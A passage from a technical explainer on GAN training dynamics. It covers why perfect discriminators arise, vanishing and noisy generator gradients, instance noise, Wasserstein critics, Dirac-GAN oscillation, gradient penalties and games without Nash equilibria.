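This difference isn't visible in a plot of D. The slope of D is D(1 − D) times the slope of the logit, so D looks flat at x = 6 in both cases. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes the optimal discriminator as nearly flat around real and generated samples and recommends a smoothed version. D is nearly flat in the Gaussian example too, but the logit isn't, so switching to the non-saturating loss would be enough.

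The saturating gradient is also noisy, which its value at x = 6 alone doesn't show. Its average over all generated samples is about 0.012, and nearly all of that comes from the rare samples near x = 3. Only about one sample in 740 falls below 3, so more than nine in ten batches of 64 contain no such sample.

When p and q both have densities, the slope of the optimal logit is the slope of log p minus the slope of log q. *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) uses the same difference to describe generator updates. The difference is zero only where the two slopes are equal. A discriminator can be both perfect and flat at all the generated samples only if p and q occupy different parts of the space.

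### Why a perfect discriminator exists

The mean cross-entropy of a discriminator can't fall below log 2 − JSD. When Arjovsky and Bottou trained discriminators to convergence, the loss went to zero, which implies the JSD was at its maximum of log 2. They explained this by arguing that both distributions lie on low-dimensional surfaces (manifolds) in the space of images.

For the data, *From GAN to WGAN* (Weng, 2019) reasons informally that a dog should have two ears and a tail, and a skyscraper should be straight and tall. Restrictions like these exclude nearly all combinations of pixel values. For the generator, the reason is that the noise usually has fewer dimensions than the image, as the first section explained. Having fewer dimensions isn't enough by itself, because some continuous curves can fill a whole square, but Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a network built from standard layers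 can't fill a higher-dimensional space this way.

Two such surfaces hardly ever overlap. In general position, surfaces of dimensions a and b in a d-dimensional space meet in a set of dimension a + b − d, or don't meet at all if that number is negative. In three dimensions, two planes cross in a line, which has no area, and two lines usually don't meet. A generator that turns 128 random numbers into 12,288 pixel values would normally miss the data unless the data's surface had at least 12,160 dimensions.

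Arjovsky and Bottou's Theorem 2.1 states that if the supports of the data and generator distributions lie in two disjoint compact (closed and bounded) sets, some smooth discriminator D outputs 1 on all the data and 0 on all generated samples, and its gradient is zero at every point of both sets. In the proof, D is 1 within δ/3 of the data's set and 0 within δ/3 of the generator's, where δ is the smallest distance between the sets, and it changes smoothly between these regions.

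Theorem 2.2 extends this to surfaces that cross. It assumes that both surfaces have fewer dimensions than the space, that they cross only in the general way described above, and that neither distribution assigns positive probability to a part of its surface with zero area. A perfect discriminator then still exists, and it is constant around almost every sample. The exceptions lie on the crossing, where samples fall with probability 0. Arjovsky and Bottou justify the condition on crossings by proving that surfaces satisfy it with probability 1 after small, independent random shifts.

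In these cases, the JSD is log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, however close together the surfaces are. A generator could produce excellent images and still have the maximum JSD.

### From a perfect discriminator to the generator's gradient

Theorem 2.4 concerns the saturating loss. Let D* be the perfect, locally constant discriminator, and suppose that D differs from it by less than ε, counting differences in both output and slope. Let M bound how strongly the generator's outputs respond to its parameters. Then the size of the generator's gradient is less than

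Mε/(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01, this is about 1% of M, and it goes to zero as D approaches D*. Because ε includes the difference in slope, the theorem assumes that D becomes flat and doesn't prove that training flattens it. The assumption matters little for this loss, because the saturating gradient is D times the logit's slope and so vanishes as D goes to zero unless the logit steepens extremely fast.

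Theorem 2.6 concerns the non-saturating loss, whose gradient at a sample is minus the slope of D divided by D. Near a perfect discriminator, D and its slope are both close to zero at generated samples, so their ratio depends on the errors in each. Arjovsky and Bottou model these errors as independent Gaussian noise at every point. The ratio of two such errors follows a Cauchy distribution. Its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite and averaging over a batch doesn't reduce its spread.

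They acknowledge that the independence assumption is too strong, and it fails for any discriminator with a sigmoid output. The slope of such a discriminator is D(1 − D) times the slope of the logit, so dividing by D leaves a finite value. Gaussian errors around zero would also make D negative half the time, leaving log D undefined. The theorem therefore doesn't describe real discriminators, although their gradients may be large and noisy for other reasons.

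### Training new discriminators against a frozen generator

Arjovsky and Bottou also measured these gradients. They trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose samples were already very good. The saturating gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 updates.

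The non-saturating gradient instead grew quickly and became noisier, except when the DCGAN had already converged. Generator updates that used it clearly lowered sample quality.

If the logit had become flat at the generated samples, both gradients would have shrunk. Instead, the non-saturating gradient grew. Since 1 − D is close to 1 for a confident discriminator, this growth means that the logit became steeper. The saturating gradient therefore shrank because the sigmoid saturated, and these were not the flat discriminators of Theorems 2.1 and 2.2.

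The gradient of the logit can be large and still point in an unhelpful direction. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that DCGAN images contain a faint checkerboard pattern. A discriminator that separates real from generated images within 50 updates has probably found something similar. Its gradient would then push the generator to make large changes to fine pixel patterns without improving the objects in the picture. This might also explain why Fedus and colleagues got worse results when they updated the discriminator very often, but neither experiment tested this.

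Training does not always find a near-perfect discriminator, even when one exists. In the earlier comparison of two-sample tests, the classifiers did barely better than chance on StyleGAN-XL images.

A nearly perfect discriminator doesn't necessarily stop the generator from learning. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) trained a DCGAN with the non-saturating loss on photographs of bedrooms and used the discriminator's loss to estimate the JSD. The estimate stayed level or rose as the samples improved, and was often close to its maximum of log 2. They concluded that the JSD is a poor measure of progress, but the result also shows that the generator could learn while the estimate was near its maximum.

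### One optimal discriminator among many

In *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) dispute the standard argument that a constant JSD means a zero gradient. Training uses finite sets of real and generated samples, and two finite sets with no point in common always have a JSD of log 2, even if they come from the same Gaussian. If the standard argument were right, no GAN could learn, yet GANs such as DCGAN did learn without any special constraint on the discriminator.

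The slope of the maximized objective can differ from the gradient the generator receives. Suppose all the data lie at x = 0 and all generated samples at x = θ. The best possible V is 0 for every θ other than 0, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero there. But a generator step keeps the discriminator fixed and follows the logit's slope at θ. A logit that is very high at 0 and very low at θ brings V close to 0, whatever its slope at θ. In the previous section, the two gradients were equal because the overlapping densities of p and q determined the optimal logit around each sample as well as at it.

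Franceschi and colleagues' general result is that if the discriminator can be any function, its training problem has either no solution or infinitely many, all of which agree on the training samples. At the samples, some of these solutions are flat, some slope in arbitrary directions, and some have no derivative. Because there is no unique optimal discriminator, its gradient is undefined rather than zero. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) still gives the older account, in which an optimal discriminator has a steep boundary between the supports and is nearly flat around generated samples.

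In practice, the network's architecture and training determine which solution the discriminator approaches. Franceschi and colleagues study this in the limit of very wide networks, where training adds a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centred on each training sample, to the initial logit. The kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on the architecture and the initialization. It extends the logit to the space between samples, where the loss does not constrain it. They prove that the resulting logit is unique, and that it is smooth everywhere if the activation functions are smooth and almost everywhere with ReLU activations and bias terms.

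The paper also includes experiments, because a well-defined gradient can still be small or misleading. The data came from eight Gaussians arranged in a ring, and freely moving points replaced the generator. With a linear discriminator loss and the infinite-width ReLU network, the points matched the target distribution perfectly. The main experiments used linear and squared losses, so they support conclusions about the original cross-entropy GAN only indirectly.

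The theory also suggests why long discriminator training makes gradients grow. With the linear loss, the change in the discriminator's output is proportional to training time, so its slope keeps increasing. The frozen-DCGAN experiment showed similar growth under cross-entropy. Franceschi and colleagues see this growth as a reason for the common practice of updating the discriminator only a few times per generator step.

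*Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a language model partly against a discriminator and takes a related precaution, updating the discriminator only when the discriminator's accuracy on the latest generated batch falls below a threshold. The language model learns by reinforcement learning from the discriminator's scores, not its gradient, so a flat logit is not the concern there. A discriminator that is too strong can evidently cause problems other than vanishing gradients.

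### Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs

If p and q don't overlap because they lie on thin surfaces, adding random noise can spread them out until they do. Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues (2016) introduced this technique as "instance noise" in *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution*, where they trained a GAN to sharpen low-resolution images. They blamed the instability of GANs on non-overlapping supports, which many different discriminators can separate perfectly. To fix this, they added noise to both real and generated images before passing them to the discriminator, and gradually reduced the noise during training. They argued that enough noise makes it safe to train the discriminator to convergence at every step.

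Two point masses show how this works. Place the data at 0 and the generated samples at θ, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both. The optimal logit is then

s(x) = θ(θ/2 − x)/σ²

With θ = 6 and σ = 1, this equals 18 − 6x, as in the first example. The table shows how the noise level changes the gradients at x = 6.

| σ | Logit | Slope of the logit | Saturating gradient size | Non-saturating gradient size |
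|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −72 | −24 | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 24 |
| 1 | −18 | −6 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.67 | 0.079 | 0.59 |

As the noise decreases, the saturating gradient vanishes and the non-saturating gradient grows, as in the frozen-DCGAN experiment. With more noise, both gradients are moderate and closer in size.

Arjovsky and Bottou independently proposed the same remedy of adding noise and derived the resulting gradient. It pulls each generated sample toward data points, most strongly toward nearby ones, and pushes it away from other generated samples. They warn that noise must be added in the generator's step as well as the discriminator's. Otherwise, the generator optimizes over a surface of zero volume, where the discriminator's errors don't affect its loss, and may find meaningless images that happen to get high scores.

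They also relate the noisy problem to the original one. If V is the total variance of the noise (not the value function here) and C is the diameter of a ball that contains both noisy distributions, then

W(p, q) ≤ 2√V + 2C √JSD(noisy p, noisy q)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions without noise. Training can reduce the second term, and lowering the noise reduces the first, which is why a schedule of decreasing noise makes sense.

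The right amount of noise is hard to choose. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* warns that more noise makes the model learn a noisy distribution instead of the intended one, and that the best level depends on the distance between the surfaces and on the discriminator's capacity. If real and generated samples receive the same Gaussian noise, the noisy distributions match only when the clean ones do, so an ideal discriminator could still detect any difference. In practice, though, details finer than the noise are very hard for a discriminator to detect.

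*Stable Audio 3* (2026), a sound generator, still uses this method. Its training procedure adds noise to real and generated samples before the discriminator compares them. The level of this noise is chosen separately from the noise level at which the generator works.

### The Wasserstein distance

Another approach is to replace the JSD with a measure that depends on how far apart the distributions are. For point masses at 0 and θ, the Wasserstein distance is |θ|, the distance all the probability has to move. The JSD is 0.693 whether the gap is 6, 1 or 0.1, and drops to 0 only when the points coincide. Arjovsky and colleagues made the same point with the parallel lines described in the previous section.

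"Wasserstein GAN" proves that the Wasserstein distance changes continuously with the generator's parameters whenever the generator's outputs do, and that under mild further conditions it has a gradient almost everywhere. Neither statement holds in general for the JSD or the KL divergences. The paper also proves that if a sequence of generators drives the JSD to zero, the Wasserstein distance goes to zero too, but the converse is false. The Wasserstein distance is weaker in this sense, and a generator can reduce it by moving closer to the data, even without overlapping it.

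Computing the distance from its definition would mean searching over all ways to move the probability, which is infeasible for images. A theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives an equivalent form:

W(p, q) = max over f of E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(x)]

The maximum is over 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) trains a network called the critic to serve as f. The critic outputs any real number instead of a probability, and the generator minimizes −E_q[f(x)]. For N(0, 1) and N(6, 1), the best critic is f(x) = −x, up to a constant. It gives W = 6 and has a slope of −1 at every sample, however far the generator is from the data.

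Arjovsky and colleagues bounded the critic's slope by clipping each of its weights to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after every update. The bound is an unknown constant, so training estimates the Wasserstein distance only up to a scale factor. They called clipping a "clearly terrible" method because a wide range makes the critic slow to train and a narrow one can make gradients vanish inside a deep critic.

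They updated the critic five times per generator step and recommended training it as close to its optimum as possible, since a better critic should give a more reliable gradient. On the bedroom photographs, the critic's estimate fell as the samples improved, unlike the estimated JSD. The WGAN also produced usable images after they removed batch normalization from the generator and gave every layer the same number of filters, changes that made the standard GAN fail. But training sometimes became unstable with high learning rates or when the critic's optimizer used momentum.

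### The distance or the bounded slope

These results don't show that the Wasserstein distance was responsible, because a WGAN also limits the critic's slope. A cross-entropy discriminator can have the same limit. With the data at 0, generated samples at 6 and a logit whose slope can't exceed 1 in size, the best logit between the two points is s(x) = 3 − x. As a sample starts to move from 6 toward the data, its saturating gradient is 0.047 and its non-saturating gradient is 0.95. The limit keeps the sigmoid from saturating completely. It also makes the best logit slope all the way from the generated samples to the data, because a flat stretch would make the difference between the logits at the two points smaller than the limit allows.

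Fedus and colleagues tested the separation on real images by keeping the non-saturating cross-entropy loss and adding the gradient penalty that an improved WGAN uses in place of clipping. This term penalizes the discriminator when the size of its gradient differs from 1 at points between real and generated samples. On coloured digits, faces and CIFAR-10, the penalty made the non-saturating GAN less sensitive to its settings and tended to improve its best results. The penalized GAN with one discriminator update per generator step performed about as well as the improved WGAN with five. The WGAN's samples got worse when it used only one update. On faces, the WGAN failed to produce recognizable images at some settings.

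Franceschi and colleagues argue that useful gradients don't require even an explicit Lipschitz constraint. In their theory, a discriminator trained on the WGAN's loss without any constraint gives the generator the gradient of an MMD, the kernel-based distance from the section on two-sample tests, provided the discriminator restarts from zero at each generator step. The kernel comes from the network's architecture and smooths the samples much as instance noise does. This contradicts the common claim that GANs need a Lipschitz constraint to avoid vanishing gradients, but the result holds only for very wide networks and depends on the restart, which ordinary training doesn't use.

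*Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) gives the weaker distance as the "usual intuition" for why the WGAN is stable. Experiments by Fedus and colleagues suggest instead that much of the benefit comes from controlling the discriminator's slope.

*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* avoids the problem by changing what the discriminator scores. Its generator predicts a velocity (the direction and speed at which a sample should move), and the discriminator's score is a linear function of that velocity. An optimal discriminator gives the generator's prediction a score of −1, and a linear function that takes the value −1 can't have zero slope. The gradient therefore doesn't vanish even when the discriminator is optimal, and in practice the method trained properly without gradient penalties.

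## Oscillation around the equilibrium

A generator can receive a strong gradient at every step and still never converge. Each network's updates change the other's loss, so the two can circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

Gradient descent on a single loss can't cycle if the steps are small enough, because the loss falls wherever the gradient isn't zero, so the parameters never return to a point they have left. In a two-player game, no single quantity has to fall. The game V = x² − y² from the first section doesn't cycle, because gradient steps move both x and y straight toward 0. But if V = xy, with x minimizing V and y maximizing it, then x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. This motion is always perpendicular to the line joining (x, y) to the equilibrium at (0, 0), so the pair moves in a circle.

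The two cases differ in their Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the players' rates of change. Near an equilibrium, an eigenvalue a + ib of this matrix describes a part of the displacement that changes as exp(at) while rotating at rate b. If a is negative for every eigenvalue, training converges when it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. If any a is positive, the equilibrium is unstable. For V = x² − y², both eigenvalues are −2, and for V = xy they are ±i, which gives pure rotation.

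For a single loss, the Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) points out that this rules out rotation around a minimum. In a zero-sum game, the terms that couple the players enter the Jacobian with opposite signs, so it isn't symmetric. Guarantees for one loss may therefore fail for two players. For example, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum. This is enough for gradient descent on a single loss to converge, but not for gradient descent-ascent, according to *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026).

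### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two parameters. All the data lie at x = 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator's logit is s(x) = ψx. They named this model the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. The logit at the data is always 0, so the value function is

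V = −log 2 − log(1 + exp(ψθ))

In their paper, the discriminator's output is higher for generated samples, the reverse of the usual convention. This flips the sign of ψ and the direction of rotation but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Restricting the logit to a straight line doesn't lower the maximum of V over ψ here, which is still a constant plus the JSD.

Let D be the discriminator's output at the generated sample. With infinitely small steps, the generator lowers V and the discriminator raises it according to

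dθ/dt = Dψ
dψ/dt = −Dθ

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where D = ½. The Jacobian there has zeros on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries ½ and −½, so its eigenvalues are ±i/2.

The distance from the equilibrium stays constant from any starting point, because the rate of change of θ² + ψ² is 2θDψ − 2ψDθ = 0. The eigenvalues alone don't establish this, since a system whose eigenvalues have zero real part can still converge slowly.

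Suppose training starts at θ = 1 with a flat logit, ψ = 0. The generated sample lies to the right of the data, so the discriminator makes its slope negative, which moves the generator left. When the generator reaches the data at θ = 0, the slope is at its steepest, ψ = −1, so the generator moves past it. The slope then flattens, returning to 0 when the generator is at θ = −1, and the same motion starts in the opposite direction. Near the equilibrium, a full cycle takes 4π, or about 12.6, units of time.

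When θ = 0, V equals −log 4 for every ψ, so no gradient pushes the discriminator's slope back to zero. Any remaining slope then moves a perfect generator off the data. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same thing happens whenever the data lie on a thin surface. The logit can be zero everywhere on the surface and still have a nonzero slope in directions leading off it, and the classification loss doesn't penalize that slope.

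### What finite steps do

Real training takes steps of a finite size h. If both players update simultaneously, each step multiplies θ² + ψ² by exactly 1 + h²D². Near the equilibrium, the distance from it therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + h²/4) per step. For h = 0.1, this is 0.12% per step, or 17% over the 126 steps of a full turn. A smaller step slows the outward spiral but can't reverse it.

If the players alternate, the discriminator responds to the generator's updated parameter. Near the equilibrium, these alternating updates conserve θ² + ψ² + (h/2)θψ, so the parameters stay on an ellipse as long as h is below 4. In simulations, Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles with no sign of convergence. They proved that extra discriminator updates don't make the parameters converge. Five discriminator updates per generator update speed up the rotation and lower the limit on h to about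 1.8, but the eigenvalues of the combined update still have an absolute value of 1.

Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, makes the spiral worse. It speeds up descent on a single loss because successive gradients point in similar directions. In a rotating system, the previous step points slightly outward compared with the current one. With β = 0.5 and h = 0.1, simultaneous updates move the Dirac-GAN outward by about 1.4% per step instead of 0.12%. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) derives differential equations for both update orders with momentum and applies the same eigenvalue test. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues train their image generator without momentum in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) to avoid worsening these dynamics.

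### Damping the rotation with a gradient penalty

To stop the cycle, the discriminator needs a reason to return to zero slope. Mescheder and colleagues add a penalty on the squared slope of the logit at real samples, called R1:

R1 = (γ/2) E_p[‖∇s(x)‖²]

R2 is the same penalty averaged over generated samples. In the Dirac-GAN, the slope is ψ everywhere, so both equal γψ²/2, and the discriminator's equation becomes

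dψ/dt = −Dθ − γψ

The equilibrium stays at θ = ψ = 0, but the Jacobian's lower-right entry is now −γ. The eigenvalues satisfy λ² + γλ + ¼ = 0, which gives

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼)

Both real parts are negative for every positive γ. The "decay rate" in the table is the rate of the slowest exponential decay toward the equilibrium.

| γ | Eigenvalues | Decay rate | Motion near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
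| 0 | ±0.5i | 0 | Cycle |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | 0.05 | Slow inward spiral |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | 0.5 | Fastest approach, no rotation |
| 2 | −0.134 and −1.866 | 0.134 | Slower approach, no rotation |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.975 | 0.025 | Very slow approach, no rotation |

At γ = 1, the system is critically damped, so it reaches equilibrium as fast as possible without oscillating. A stronger penalty keeps the slope so small that the generator hardly moves.

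The penalty also allows training to converge with finite steps. For a simultaneous update with step size h, an eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian becomes 1 + hλ, which must have absolute value below 1 for convergence. For γ up to 1, this means h < 4γ. A weak penalty of γ = 0.01 requires a step size below 0.04, and without a penalty no step size gives convergence.

Instance noise, described in the previous section, damps the Dirac-GAN in the same way. Noise with standard deviation σ gives the same eigenvalues as a penalty with γ = σ²/2.

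### Slow convergence with the non-saturating loss

When the generator minimizes −log D, its equation becomes dθ/dt = (1 − D)ψ. At the equilibrium, D and 1 − D are both ½, so the eigenvalues are still ±i/2. Away from it, the two players' speeds no longer match, and

d/dt (θ² + ψ²) = 2θψ(1 − 2D)

D exceeds ½ exactly when θψ is positive, so the right-hand side is never positive, and the distance shrinks. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance goes to zero like 1/√t, much more slowly than an exponential. Near the equilibrium, the squared distance w = θ² + ψ² falls at an average rate of w²/8 over each turn. Reducing the distance from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 79,000 units of time, or 6,300 turns. With the saturating loss and an R1 penalty of γ = 0.1, the same reduction takes about 46 units.

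This convergence requires infinitely small steps. Simultaneous updates of size h add about h²w/4 to w at each step, while the loss removes about hw²/8. The two balance at w = 2h, so for h = 0.1 the system ends up circling the equilibrium at a distance of about √0.2 ≈ 0.45. The non-saturating loss corrects weak gradients early in training but barely improves stability late in training.

### Local convergence in general GANs

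The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case, because all its data lie at one point. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) had proved a local stability result for more general distributions in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*. Their proof could not use the usual theory of games, which assumes that the value function is convex in the minimizing player's parameters. That assumption fails even in the Dirac-GAN, where V is concave in θ for every nonzero ψ.

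Their main theorem assumes that the equilibrium generator matches the data, that the logit is zero there, and that the discriminator can detect any small departure of the generator from the data. All generators near the equilibrium must also have the same support as the data. The Jacobian then consists of four blocks:

| | Generator parameters | Discriminator parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's rate of change | 0 | −Bᵀ |
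| Discriminator's rate of change | B | −Q |

B describes how the networks affect each other. The generator's own block is zero because V is the same for every generator when the logit is zero. For cross-entropy, Q = ½ E_p[g(x) g(x)ᵀ], where g(x) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the discriminator's parameters.

Let (a, b) be an eigenvector of length 1, with a for the generator's part and b for the discriminator's. The coupling terms cancel from the real part of its eigenvalue, leaving −b*Qb, where b* is the conjugate transpose of b. If Q is positive definite, this is negative unless b = 0. If b were 0, the second row of the matrix would give Ba = 0, and since the discriminator detects every change in the generator, a would be 0 too, which is impossible for a vector of length 1. So every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The curvature of the discriminator's loss damps the discriminator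 directly and the generator through the coupling. Real networks can have many parameter settings that represent the same function, so Nagarajan and Kolter prove convergence to the whole set of equivalent equilibria. The non-saturating loss has the same Jacobian at the equilibrium, so the theorem also applies to it.

In the Dirac-GAN, g(x) = x and all the data lie at 0, so Q = 0 and the damping disappears. It also violates the assumption about supports, because a point mass at θ has a different support for every θ.

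Suppose the data are Gaussian with standard deviation σ around 0, and the generator produces the same Gaussian around θ. Then Q = σ²/2, which has the same effect as an R1 penalty with γ = σ²/2. For σ = 0.1, γ is only 0.005. The theorem still applies, but halving the distance to the equilibrium takes about 277 units of time, or 22 turns, and the step size for simultaneous updates must be below 0.02. Mescheder and colleagues warn that training can go badly even on a distribution with a density if that distribution is concentrated near a lower-dimensional surface.

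For distributions that lie exactly on such surfaces, they proved that training with R1 or R2 converges locally. The penalty adds a term to Q that measures how much a change in the discriminator's parameters alters the slope of the logit at the data. It therefore damps parameter changes that do not change the logit on the data but do change its slope in directions leading off the surface. R1 and R2 add the same term because real and generated samples have the same distribution at the equilibrium. The theorem still assumes that the generator can match the data and that the discriminator can detect any small mismatch.

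The paper's summary of the known results follows. "Yes" means that a method converges locally under the paper's assumptions, and "no" means that it doesn't always do so.

| Method | Both distributions have densities | General case |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN without a penalty | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) | No | No |
| WGAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) | No | No |
| DRAGAN | Yes | No |
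| Instance noise | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimization | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted zero-centred penalty | Yes | Yes |
| R1 | Yes | Yes |
| R2 | Yes | Yes |

DRAGAN, like WGAN-GP, pulls the size of the discriminator's gradient toward a nonzero target. The weighted penalty is an earlier approximation to instance noise, and Mescheder and colleagues dropped its weights to obtain R1 and R2. Consensus optimization penalizes the squared gradients of both players with respect to their parameters. In the Dirac-GAN, it gives the eigenvalues −γ/4 ± i/2, but in deep networks it can create new attractors that are not equilibria of the game.

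Mescheder and colleagues identified other kinds of equilibria at which the original GAN can be stable without a penalty, but they couldn't say when these exist for high-dimensional data. On four two-dimensional datasets, the R1 and R2 penalties did only slightly better than unpenalized training. The difference was larger on photographs of the thousand ImageNet classes and on 1024 × 1024 images of faces, where unpenalized training soon produced repetitive images and training with R1 remained stable.

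Huang and colleagues extended the local guarantee to the relativistic pairing loss, which classifies the difference between the logits of a real and a generated sample. In the Dirac-GAN, this loss differs from the original only by a constant, so without a penalty it also cycles. The guarantee does not cover early training, when the networks are far from equilibrium. They found that training with R1 alone could diverge during this period, as the next section describes.

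### Why Wasserstein GANs keep moving

The Wasserstein distance gives the generator a gradient even when the distributions don't overlap, but it doesn't remove the rotation. In the Dirac-GAN, the critic is ψx with ψ between −1 and 1. The best critic has ψ = −1 when θ is positive and ψ = 1 when θ is negative, so it has to jump between these values as the generator crosses the data. A fixed number of gradient steps can't produce this jump, because the critic's gradient is −θ, which vanishes as the generator approaches the data. While ψ is inside its limits, simultaneous updates multiply the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²) per step. Mescheder and colleagues note that keeping the critic exactly optimal during training might restore convergence.

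The WGAN can oscillate even when the distributions have densities. Its loss is linear in the critic's output, so it has no curvature and Q is zero for any data distribution. In an example from Nagarajan and Kolter, the data and noise are uniform between −1 and 1, the generator is az and the discriminator is wx². The original GAN converges to a = 1, while the WGAN orbits the equilibrium.

Near the equilibrium, the gradient penalty in WGAN-GP pushes the critic's slope away from zero, whereas R1 pushes it toward zero. The slope then moves even a perfect generator off the data. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has nevertheless worked well in practice and leave the explanation to later research. A generator that keeps moving but stays close to the data may still produce good images.

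### Two-time-scale updates

Another approach gives the discriminator a higher learning rate than the generator. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proved that this converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can improve by making a small change alone. The proof requires both learning rates to shrink during training, and the generator's to become negligible compared with the discriminator's. The discriminator can then approach its optimum before the generator moves far.

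The proof assumes that, for each fixed generator, the discriminator converges to a local optimum that changes smoothly with the generator. The Dirac-GAN has no such optimum, because for any positive θ, a steeper negative slope gives a higher V. Mescheder and colleagues found that two-time-scale updates did not help there. If the discriminator learns r times as fast as the generator, the eigenvalues become ±i√r/2, so the system rotates faster but still has no damping.

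A faster discriminator amplifies existing damping. With an R1 penalty of γ = 0.1, making the discriminator ten times as fast raises the decay rate from 0.05 to 0.5. Heusel and colleagues suggest using weight decay, a penalty on the squared parameters, to satisfy their assumption. In the Dirac-GAN, weight decay is the same as R1.

In experiments by Heusel and colleagues, separate learning rates improved the FID of DCGANs and of WGAN-GP on several image datasets. The theorem doesn't fully explain the improvement, because it requires gradients that change smoothly and so excludes networks with ReLU activations. They also caution that the ratio of learning rates is not the ratio of time scales, since the same parameter change can disturb one network more than the other, and the generator can sometimes have the higher learning rate.

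### Damping from other sources

R1 and R2 penalize the discriminator, but a penalty on the generator can also damp the oscillation. Nagarajan and Kolter add to the generator's loss the squared norm of the gradient of V with respect to the discriminator's parameters. A larger gradient means a larger change in the discriminator at its next update, so the penalty steers the generator away from updates that would cause such a change. It makes both the original GAN and the WGAN locally stable.

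*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) pulls the generator toward a moving average of its own past. The average of a circular path is its centre, so this pull points inward. In the Dirac-GAN, the average is a third variable, and the paper proves that all three eigenvalues have negative real parts however weak or strong the pull is, as long as it is positive.

*Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) applies the eigenvalue test to a simplified GAN in many dimensions. Each direction the generator learns has its own 2 × 2 Jacobian, so training can be stable in some directions of the data and unstable in others. A direction is stable exactly when its Jacobian has a negative trace and a positive determinant. The Dirac-GAN without a penalty has a determinant of ¼ and fails this condition only because its trace is zero.

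Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, treat the parameters as moving objects and add friction to their velocities. They prove that with enough friction the velocities decay exponentially, whatever the second derivatives of the loss. In their experiments, this method spiralled into the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN while the baseline kept cycling. They also applied it to StyleGAN2-ADA, a large image generator. But their theorem doesn't explain the convergence in their experiments, because it bounds only the velocities, and the parameters can come to rest away from the equilibrium. Solving their equations for the linearized Dirac-GAN, with a friction of 1.5 and no cross-coupling between the players, shows that the parameters stop at 95% of their starting distance from the equilibrium.

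### Games without a Nash equilibrium

All the local theorems assume that an equilibrium exists, but *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) shows that there may not be one. The usual equilibrium, with q = p and D = ½, requires a generator that can match the data.

Suppose the data are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generator can produce any Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most 1. Against the generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the optimal logit is

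s(x) = 3x²/8 − log 2

The optimal logit is −0.69 at the centre and 2.68 at x = 3, because values far from 0 are more common in the data than in the generator's samples. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator's loss falls the further it shifts its mean in either direction. The same holds for every other generator in the family, because its Gaussian is narrower than the data and the optimal logit is therefore a parabola that opens upward. No generator is a best response to its own optimal discriminator, so the game has no Nash equilibrium, even though the JSD still has a minimum.

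Farnia and Ozdaglar prove versions of this result for several dimensions, for other f-divergences and for Wasserstein GANs. But a Wasserstein GAN does have an equilibrium when the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, so the result doesn't hold for every limited generator.

They also trained two kinds of WGAN and a cross-entropy GAN with a restricted discriminator on handwritten digits and on faces. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. If training had reached a local Nash equilibrium, the generator's loss could not have fallen, but in all six cases it fell rapidly and the images deteriorated.

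Berard and colleagues reached the same conclusion by computing the largest eigenvalues of trained GANs on a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most of the networks had reached points that were stable when both players kept training, but the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss instead of a minimum. If the generator moves down from the saddle, the discriminator responds, and the direction that led down now leads up. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball that stays on a saddle because the saddle rotates.

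The eigenvalues also had large imaginary parts, so rotation occurs in real networks as well as in the Dirac-GAN. Those of the non-saturating GAN lay close to the imaginary axis, while those of WGAN-GP indicated more damping. This reverses the ranking in the table above, but the table concerns exact convergence when the generator can match the data, which these generators probably couldn't do.

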